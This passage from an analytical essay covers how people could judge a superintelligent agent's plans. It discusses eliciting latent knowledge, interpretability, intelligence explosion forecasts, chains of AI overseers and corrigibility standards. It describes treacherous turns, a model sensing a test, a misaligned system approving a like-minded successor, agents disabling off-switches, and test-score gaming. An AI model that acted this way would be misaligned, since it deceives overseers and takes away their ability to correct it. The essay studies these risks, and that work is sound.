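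Lang and colleagues mention another danger that the model leaves out. People may learn the outcome from the AI itself, as when a system that manages someone's savings assures her that they are growing. The cooling agent would probably write many of the reports that the council read. Good reports, like the experts' approval, are evidence for a plan only to the extent that a bad plan would have produced worse reports.

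### The diamond in the vault

The council could install more instruments, but an agent that understood them better than their makers did could find ways to falsify those readings too. It might be better to find out what the agent expects to happen, which is the aim of eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is what an agent's internal state represents about the world, whether or not the agent reports it.

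Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrate the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for people to operate. A model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good. That sequence might stop a thief, but it might also let him take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, since the video would look just as good.

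To forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the swap somehow. So Christiano and colleagues propose training a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. The trouble is that two very different reporters would pass this training:

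- The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and says that.

| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a fake that nobody could detect | "No" | "Yes" |

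The training examples resemble the top two rows, because people can't label the bottom one. Both reporters therefore get perfect scores, and nobody knows which of them training would produce. If people mislabel examples, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get harder examples. Someone could tamper with the vault in secret and label the result herself, since she knows things an observer would miss. But a reporter could answer correctly on these examples by simulating a very thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to people.

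AI assistants could first teach people more physics, through methods such as debate. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if these methods worked perfectly, training can give a predictor knowledge that would take far more computation to turn into explanations people can follow. People could instead adopt the predictor's own picture of the world, but that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so they couldn't use it to label anything.

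They reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their argument doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. A developer might well get a direct translator by luck. But the council couldn't tell that this had happened, because the two reporters' answers differ only where it can't check them.

### Letting later people judge

A perfect reporter would answer factual questions, but the council also wants to know whether the plan is good. Christiano and colleagues suggest that factual answers may be enough. They limit the reporter to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer, such as whether the people on camera are alive or are actors. They then build a judgement of distant outcomes from many small steps:

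1. A person considers the versions of herself that might exist tomorrow under different actions. She asks the reporter whether each is fed, unhurt and so on, and picks the one she would most trust to decide for her.
2. That version picks a version from the following day in the same way, and the process continues for a long time.
3. The AI chooses its action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

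As with other appeals to idealised preferences, the final judge is someone wiser than we are. But she becomes wiser by living safely and learning at her own pace, and people today only have to recognise whether she is safe. The AI doesn't need to know what she will conclude. It can keep people safe, keep options open and wait for them to decide. It gains nothing by making people easy to please, because the person who judges a future doesn't live in it.

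Small errors could add up over so many steps. If each daily choice had a 99.9 percent chance of preserving sound judgement, and nobody ever corrected a mistake, the chance of sound judgement lasting ten years would be under 3 percent. Christiano and colleagues reply that people run the same risk in ordinary life, since everyone's choices today shape who they are tomorrow. That reply is fair for people among their equals, who often correct each other, but weaker if a superintelligent agent is trying to influence them.

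They also discuss such an agent. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows a woman a ten-second advert, and five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. She wouldn't notice anything wrong at any step. But if the AI compares all the adverts she might have seen, it will find that almost every other version of her thinks paperclips are a waste of time. It can then discount the version who wants to make paperclips, even if nobody understands how the advert worked.

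This test can also go wrong. If people stay sane only in air much like today's and slowly lose their minds in most other mixtures, the sane version would be the outlier. Christiano and colleagues would therefore favour conditions like those that people are adapted to. By that standard, an ocean full of a new compound is a reason for caution, though so is another decade of warming. They offer these ideas as a rough sketch.

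### The search for honest reports

The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a way to avoid relying on a reporter's answers. Researchers would look at how the predictor arrives at its forecast. Normally it forecasts a picture of a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If it makes the same forecast for some other reason, they should be suspicious, even if they can't tell what happened. This would suit a vault, where things normally stay the same. It would help the council less, because the cooling plan is supposed to work in a new way, so it would look abnormal whether it was good or bad.

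Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the research organisation LawZero, proposes training a model called Scientist AI to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Current models instead learn to produce what a person would say or rate highly. People could use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely another system's action is to cause harm. Later, they could turn it into an agent by asking it which actions would probably achieve a goal safely.

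Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that he had found mathematical conditions under which such a system would almost never do harm of its own accord. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, and a model to rival the best would cost billions. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice or that the system would be ready in time. The system also has to avoid the problem of the two reporters, because a model that had learned what well-informed people believe would give the right probability for every statement they could check. Bengio's conditions would have to rule that model out. Ball and colleagues object that a guardrail would need to be as intelligent as the system it guards, which would leave little reason to use the untrusted system. They also object that people can discover some harms only by carrying out the action.

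Other researchers try to read a model's internal states directly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest method. Researchers record the numbers inside a network while it processes text about cats, and average them to get a pattern that indicates cats. They can look for a pattern that indicates lying in the same way, but they need examples of lies that people were able to recognise. Attempts to map all of a model's concepts generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as detecting lies.

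Anthropic has had more success with translation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns a set of the model's internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards them for recovering the numbers accurately, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

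In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. It never mentioned that this might be a test, but translations of its internal states included the phrase "safety evaluation context". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, translations showed suspicion of a test more than 5 percent of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, but in most of them the model hardly ever mentioned it.

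These translations may still be wrong, because training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A false sentence can encode the right numbers if both copies interpret it the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their case studies with other methods. An evaluator who already knows what to look for can confirm a translation this way, but the council would often have nothing to compare it with.

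Researchers disagree about how much of a network people will eventually be able to interpret. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates from early audits of one large model that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this finding important, but not a sign that researchers will soon fully understand these models. Researchers would also need to learn much more than what each neuron does to know why a network chose a plan.

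Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team no longer makes fully understanding models its main aim, and now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025 (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translations of models' internal states, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

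Translation also depends on having words for what the model represents. People may have no words for why the weekly doses vary, but they do have words for whether the agent expects the fish to survive, and the council might settle for knowing that. It would first want to test the translator on systems whose expectations it already knew, but a translator that described what people expected to read could also pass those tests.

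## Intelligence explosion: when each evaluator is replaced by the next system

People need years to develop and test translators, debate rules and better instruments. AI systems change in the meantime, and they now help improve AI. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. If one happens, the council may have tested its methods only on systems many generations older than the agent that proposes to cool the planet.

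### Good's argument and its premises

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition leaves open how people would know whether to believe what the machine told them.

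In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as a series of separate premises. He used "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without aiming at it, so engineers should be able to produce it too.
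2. If there is AI, there will be AI+. People will probably build AI by a method that they can extend, for example by making a network larger. Parents can't extend their method in this way to have cleverer children.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, because each system can design a better one.

It follows that there will be AI++, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents it.

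The argument depends most on its third premise, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, the 25th is more than ten times as capable as the original. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, capability levels off about 21 percent above where it started.

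### When growth runs away

A simple equation covers both possibilities. Let $I$ be the ability of the best AI system, and suppose that AI does all the research:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=c\,I^{\,r}$$

The constant $c$ sets the initial pace, and $r$ measures how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. If $r=1$, the solution is $I=I_0e^{ct}$, which is ordinary exponential growth. Otherwise it is

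$$I(t)=\left[I_0^{\,1-r}+(1-r)\,c\,t\right]^{\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

The table starts from an ability of 1 and uses $c=0.5$ per year.

| $r$ | After 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.9 years | Time for each new doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 41% longer than the last |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | Same as the last |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 | Half as long as the last |

With $r=2$ the formula gives infinite ability after two years. This is physically impossible, so $r$ would have to fall at some point, but ability could rise very far first. The first column also shows that the three cases still look much alike after a year. Forecasters disagree so much because the differences between the cases are smaller than the noise in real measurements.

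The last column matters most to an evaluator. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes six months. With $r=2$, the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six and the third three. From the third doubling on, a system twice as capable arrives before anyone has finished evaluating the current one.

### Harder ideas, slow experiments

The usual reason to expect a low $r$ is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. AI research may be getting harder in the same way. If so, a more capable system would use much of its extra ability just to maintain the old pace.

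Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better ideas don't create more chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress at a company. Part of that progress comes from using more computing power, which AI hasn't sped up, so the algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. She then assumes that labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $K$ matter equally:

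$$\text{progress in algorithms}\propto\sqrt{L\,K}$$

If $K$ grows as before, doubling this progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. She guesses that AI now has to make researchers about ten times as productive, allowing for ideas having become harder to find. The same formula suggests that AI would speed up research much less than it speeds up researchers, as long as experiments stay scarce.

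Tasks that AI does badly can hold research back too. If a researcher spends half her day coding and AI makes coding instant, she can work at most twice as fast. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considered what to conclude from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's researchers produced. The rise alone doesn't show how much faster coding became. Coding might have become at least 23 times faster, with the researchers turning to other bottlenecks because more code was worth little to them, or it might have sped up less, with the extra code being more valuable.

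### Evidence from inside the companies

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. thezvi quotes their main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. They saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but they had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times and weren't confident about this.

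Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR cautions that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's guess, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

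Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access. It also reports that OpenAI, which used a similar measure and published richer data, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

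AI is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but nobody outside the company knows by how much, and one year of data isn't enough to estimate $r$. Even a firm figure would be little evidence of progress in evaluation, because models may be improving twice as fast at tasks with clear right answers without getting any better at judging what benefits people.

### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions on 10 November 2026, mainly because of METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much:

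- A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI.
- AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task has a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

The forecasters used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent trend in models' research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains reported by staff gives mid-2028. The forecasters' own detailed model, limited to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The methods mostly agree, but several of them start from the same company's data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

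The group's changing forecasts are another reason for caution. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, described an intelligence explosion in 2027. At the start of 2026, the group expected superintelligence around 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Less than three months before the November update, even in its most aggressive forecast, the group put the chance of the present speed-up at under 4 percent. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a forecast that has moved this far in one year could easily move again.

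Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the group. In Patel's (2026) interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he puts the chance of a software-only explosion over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent. He doubts that better AI could keep getting so much more out of a fixed supply of chips and data, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replies that once AI does all the research, progress will probably speed up a great deal and remove weaknesses such as models' need for so much data. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi takes a position in between and thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Even a 10 percent chance would be a good reason for the council to ask who will do the evaluating, so it doesn't need to know who is right.

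### Approving a successor without foreseeing its actions

If human understanding grows slowly while AI capability grows fast, people can evaluate the first few systems themselves, but later systems will need evaluators nearly as capable as they are. The obvious candidate to evaluate each system is the one before it. Something like this is already happening with code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that staff now have no choice but to ask one copy of a model to read the code another copy has written, although people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier.

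The older system has the same difficulty with its successor that people have with the agent. Because of Vingean uncertainty, it can't list a smarter successor's actions in advance and approve each one, so it has to judge the successor's aims and how it chooses actions. A programmer can approve a chess program this way, by confirming that it searches for winning moves and rates positions sensibly, without knowing which moves it will make. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection in a 2015 paper.

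The theory began with idealised agents that act only on what they can prove. Suppose such an agent uses a set of axioms and rules $T$, and it wants to build a successor that also uses $T$. Before it does so, it wants to prove that whatever the successor proves is true:

$$\Box_T\,\varphi\rightarrow\varphi\qquad\text{for every statement }\varphi$$

Here $\Box_T\,\varphi$ means that $T$ proves $\varphi$. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that $T$ can prove this line for a given $\varphi$ only if it can already prove $\varphi$ itself. The agent therefore has no general guarantee about proofs it hasn't seen, and those are the proofs it wants a successor to find. It can vouch for a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation must have weaker rules than the last, until eventually no rules are left. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013.

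The theorem doesn't rule out a trustworthy chain. Real AI systems don't work by proof, and in 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed that an idealised reasoner that uses probabilities can trust its own future beliefs. But the theorem does illustrate the more ordinary problem that an evaluator can't show its standards are sound by applying them. If the first system in the chain has a slightly wrong idea of benefit, it will approve a successor with the same wrong idea.

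Vingean reflection also requires a design to approve. Programmers write the part of a chess program that searches for wins, but a neural network's aims come from training, so the older system would have to work out its successor's aims from the weights, which people can't yet do reliably.

### Ten hand-overs

Suppose the agent behind the cooling plan is ten generations on from the last system that people could evaluate for themselves. Each system approved the next, so there were ten hand-overs. If each had a 95 percent chance of preserving the aims that people had checked at the start, whatever happened at the others, the chance that all ten did so is

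$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

If each hand-over has a 99 percent chance of preserving the agent's aims, the chance that they survive ten hand-overs is about 90 percent. At 95 percent per hand-over, it falls to about 60 percent. A developer could then honestly report that each approval was very likely correct, while the council still faced a two in five chance that the agent's aims had changed.

This calculation treats the hand-overs as independent, which they may not be for several reasons.

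Systems trained on similar data may share a blind spot. In the extreme case, a flaw defeats either all ten evaluators or none. The chain then succeeds 95 percent of the time, but asking another of these systems for a second opinion doesn't make it more reliable.

Reliability may also fall as the systems become harder to understand. If it is 99 percent at the first hand-over and drops by one percentage point at each later one, the chance that all ten hand-overs succeed is 57 percent.

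An error in evaluating one system can also cause errors in evaluating later ones. A misaligned fourth system might deliberately approve a fifth that shares its aims, and then no later system would have a reason to correct the mistake.

Checks from outside the chain can improve these odds. If people caught and reversed half of the failures at each step, each step's reliability would rise from 95 to 97.5 percent, and the chance that all ten hand-overs succeed would rise from 60 to 78 percent. This works only if people still understand enough to notice a failure.

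### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how reliable a single step would be. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain another model. They gave each model an Elo rating for general ability and another for its skill in each role. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability. In chess, a 400-point lead gives the stronger player an expected score of 91 percent.

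| Task | Overseer's estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the deceiver in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a simulated exercise | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50 percent. All the estimates assume the best number of intermediate overseers, and they fall further as the gap grows.

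The chains themselves gave a more hopeful result. All $n$ steps of a chain must succeed, so the chance that it works is a product:

$$p_{\text{chain}}=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}$$

Here $G_j$ is the overseer's rating for the task at step $j$, and $H_j$ is the rating of the system it oversees. Suppose the final system is 1,000 points above the first overseer, but the task gives overseers a 700-point advantage over a system of equal ability. A single overseer is then 300 points behind and succeeds 15 percent of the time. If five overseers each supervise a system 200 points above them, each has a 500-point advantage and succeeds about 95 percent of the time, so all five succeed 76 percent of the time.

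Dividing the gap into smaller steps doesn't help when the task gives overseers no advantage. With a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeds 9 percent of the time in one step and 6 percent in two. A developer should look for tasks that favour the overseer before building a chain of overseers. Engels and colleagues found that extra ability helped the overseer more than its opponent in three of the four games. The exception was finding flaws in programs, which is close to the work that AI systems now do for each other.

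These rates are rough because the models dated from early 2025 or before, researchers had instructed them to misbehave, and the games were much simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains by assuming the steps were independent. None of the games involved judging whether something benefits people, so the council can't use the rates to decide how far to trust its own chain.

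### Whether the decisive test happens only once

Engineers usually make new technology reliable by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky argues that this won't work for superintelligence. Developers can survive a system's failures and learn from them while it is too weak to overpower people. But at some point a system becomes strong enough that a failure would kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. Developers have to get that system right on the first attempt, using methods they have tested only on systems that were not yet dangerous. The earlier tests may also mislead them, because a misaligned system could behave well while it is weak and turn against people once it is strong enough to succeed, which is called a treacherous turn.

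Christiano agreed in 2022 that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but replied that people can learn from experiments before it. They can produce small versions of the failures they fear, see which methods prevent them, and improve those methods over many generations. On this gradualist view, the decisive system differs only slightly from one that people have already studied. The 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is an example of a failure that people survived. Mother Jones cites it as a case of models prioritizing good test scores over their designers' wishes.

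Christiano's distinction seems right to me as far as it goes,

 but it depends on pace. Small steps help only if people have time to study each system before the next arrives. As Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out, every faster generation leaves less time to verify a model before it helps to build the next one. Christiano himself now thinks a takeover by AI systems is possible within 6 to 12 months and, according to thezvi, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. The gradualist reply also doesn't remove the jump from systems that couldn't seize control to one that could, however similar they are in other ways.

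### Matching pace to understanding

Engels and colleagues give a formula that shows what slowing down can achieve. If a hand-over happens once in every period $\tau$, and each has a chance $p$ of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after time $t$ is

$$P(t)=(1-p)^{t/\tau}$$

With $p$ at 5 percent, this falls to one half after about 13.5 hand-overs, which takes a little over a year if hand-overs are monthly and nearly three and a half years if they are quarterly. Longer gaps postpone the danger, but they reduce the risk of each hand-over only if people use the time to understand the next system better.

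Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry in September 2026 to improve models more slowly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

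On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This would require a way to measure ability. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next word, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It also measures only the models, so it can't show whether people are keeping up.

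Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026 to measure that. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those being questioned may use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers. At least one person must show adequate understanding of each important aspect. If nobody can, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until somebody understands it, and repeated failures lead to stricter penalties.

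Auditors could check a random sample of the research instead of all of it. If a share $f$ of the research would fail an audit, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is $1-(1-f)^n$. A 99 percent chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits if a quarter of the research would fail, and 90 if only 5 percent would. Random audits are therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than a single badly understood component, which may be the one that matters.

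There are already signs of such a loss. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while people have written fewer review comments per line. They also cite a randomised experiment in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average. They expect the volume of AI-written work to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for experts.

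Bodkin and colleagues require deep understanding of the design, the code and the process, but don't expect researchers to explain the causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field already knows. A company could therefore pass every audit without anyone knowing what its model aims at. If a stricter audit also required researchers to explain those causes, every current developer would fail it. If AI systems later did research that no human could follow, even the current audit would block releases that depended on that research, and people would have to choose between keeping the rule and using the research.

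## Standards that do not require judging the benefit

If people can't judge whether an agent's plans would benefit them, they could adopt rules based on something easier to check. A landlord who knows nothing about interior design can let her tenants paint the walls but forbid them to knock any down, without judging their taste. Researchers have proposed rules based on whether people can undo an action, how large its side effects are, whether it leaves people able to pursue their own goals, and whether the agent lets people stop and correct it.

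### Actions that people can undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on AI agents that carry out tasks on computers, calls an action $a$ reversible if a second action $a^{-1}$ cancels it:

$$a^{-1}\circ a=\text{id}$$

Here $\text{id}$ means leaving the world as it was. An action is irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would cost too much.

Reversibility has two definitions when an action's results are uncertain. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action weakly reversible if, whatever it leads to, some plan might restore the starting point, and strongly reversible if some plan can end only at that point. The cooling plan may be weakly reversible, since the ocean might recover once the ships stop. A cautious council would want strong reversibility, but nobody can establish that for an ocean that has never contained the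 compound.

Reversibility is hard to judge even for ordinary software. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that AI agents use into five classes by reversibility. They count a change as exactly reversible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, someone can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message doesn't meet the last condition, because its readers may remember it. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of his ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. This wasn't an independent test, but some of the differences came from questions the council would also face, such as who can restore the earlier state.

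Undoing an action can also do damage. If an agent adds a table to a database and a colleague then enters a record in it, deleting the table returns the database to its original state but erases the colleague's work. After eleven years of cooling, people will have built farms and towns that depend on the new climate, and restoring the old one would harm them.

Nobody could follow the rule strictly. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that even lifting a finger can eventually change the weather and who is born. Applying the rule therefore requires a value judgement about which irreversible changes matter. Rejecting the cooling plan may also cause irreversible changes, if species die out during another decade of warming.

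### Penalties for side effects

A broken machine gets in the way of almost every goal that involves the machine. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used this observation to design an agent that avoids damage nobody has told it to avoid. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises the agent for changing its own ability to achieve a set of other goals, which can be random:

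$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R$ is the reward for the task, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could still do on goal $i$ after action $a$ in situation $s$. The symbol $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a robot could score 10 on each of three other goals if it stood still. A short cut would wedge a crate in a corner and change these scores to 4, 7 and 10. The scores fall by a total of 9 out of 30, so with $\lambda=0.67$ the penalty is about 0.2, and the robot goes round the crate unless the short cut earns more than that in extra reward.

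In five small simulated worlds, a version that planned ahead avoided every side effect, while an ordinary learner caused three of the five. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later found that a single random goal was enough to prevent many side effects in a larger world. The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability, so it also discourages the agent from gathering power.

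The method fails in several ways. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent in the first experiments never finished its task, because finishing ended the run and made every other goal unreachable. Delayed effects can also escape the penalty. An agent that disables its off-switch now should be penalized for all the extra time it will stay on. But if it could still disable the switch one step later, acting now gains it almost nothing over waiting one step, so with the settings in the experiments the penalty is 1 instead of 250. Comparing outcomes several steps ahead solved this in the simulation, but only the agent could make that comparison for an ocean. Naiff and Goel describe another loophole, in which the agent builds a second agent whose growing abilities don't count as its own.

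The method also measures the agent's abilities rather than people's. A superintelligent agent might achieve most goals about as easily after a fishery collapsed as before, so the collapse would add little to its penalty. But a penalty strict enough to prevent accidents might rule out huge changes that people want, such as cooling the planet.

### People's power to reach their own goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure what people can do instead. Their agent doesn't try to learn what anyone wants. It estimates the chance $V(s,g)$ that a person would achieve each possible goal $g$ if she pursued it, allowing for her mistakes, and combines these chances:

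$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_g V(s,g)^{2}$$

By this measure, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone with four goals, each of which she would reach half the time, has $\log_2(4\times 0.5^2)=0$ bits, because the measure favours reliable options. In a small simulation, a robot whose objective was to increase a person's power learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside, although it had no information that she wanted to go through.

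The agent adds up people's power in a way that favours the weakest. If one person loses her last choice, no gain to one other person who already had a choice can make up for it, but gains to two others can. Suppose three people each have two certain options. Under the authors' settings, leaving one of them with a single option and giving the other two five each counts as an improvement. A stricter setting would protect her against gains to more people, but somebody has to choose how strict it should be.

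An agent that helps only one person can easily harm others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used a related measure and found that an assistant reduced a bystander's influence in 27 to 96 percent of randomly generated environments, depending on the conditions. Counting everyone's power should reduce this problem if the agent's model of people is accurate. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) warn that training could produce a convenient but wrong model. They also expect that their agent might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped those people reach their goals.

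An agent designed to increase people's power would usually let them pause it but prevent them from destroying it, since its help makes them more powerful. If its help were valuable enough, it would disable the pause button too. A superintelligent agent's help could be very valuable, so under this standard people might lose the button when they most need it.

### A vaccine campaign and a change to voting rules

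Suppose an agent offers a country two measures. One is a vaccination campaign against a dangerous disease. The other saves money by making voters renew their registration in an app before each election. Renters move often, so many of them will forget to renew.

Suppose renters, as a group, have eight possible goals, four of which depend on winning elections, and a 90 percent chance of achieving each one. Their power is $\log_2(8\times 0.9^2)$, or 2.7 bits. The vaccine raises their chance of achieving each goal to 99 percent. The voting change halves their chance of achieving each of the four goals that depend on elections. Both measures would raise the country's average well-being, the voting change because the governments elected under the new rules would happen to govern well.

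| Standard | Vaccine campaign | Voting change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | +5 | +1 | Accept both |
| Reversibility | Nobody can take back an injection | Parliament can repeal it | Accept only the voting change |
| Renters' power | +0.3 bits | −0.7 bits | Accept only the vaccine |

The reversibility rule does badly here because it gives up the larger benefit and allows a change that weakens the people most likely to want it repealed. The voting change isn't really reversible, since politicians who won under the new rules would have to repeal it. The council could recognize this by applying Waghmare and Sufi's condition about needing nobody else's help, but it would first have to foresee how an app affects elections, and an agent could choose a change whose effects nobody foresees.

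The power measure needs the same forecast. It also registers the loss only because the example treats renters as a group. One vote rarely decides an election, so the measured loss would be close to zero if the agent measured each renter's power separately. Heitzig and Potham mention measuring the power of groups, but somebody would have to decide which groups count.

### Accepting correction and shutdown

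People could take more risks with an agent they could always stop. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) returns to a 2015 definition of corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues. It has four conditions: a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

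*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows why an agent might accept shutdown willingly. Suppose it thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to a person. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. If the agent lets her decide and she always decides correctly, the expected value is 5, because she stops only the bad action. If she is wrong with probability $e$, it is

$$5(1-e)-3e=5-8e$$

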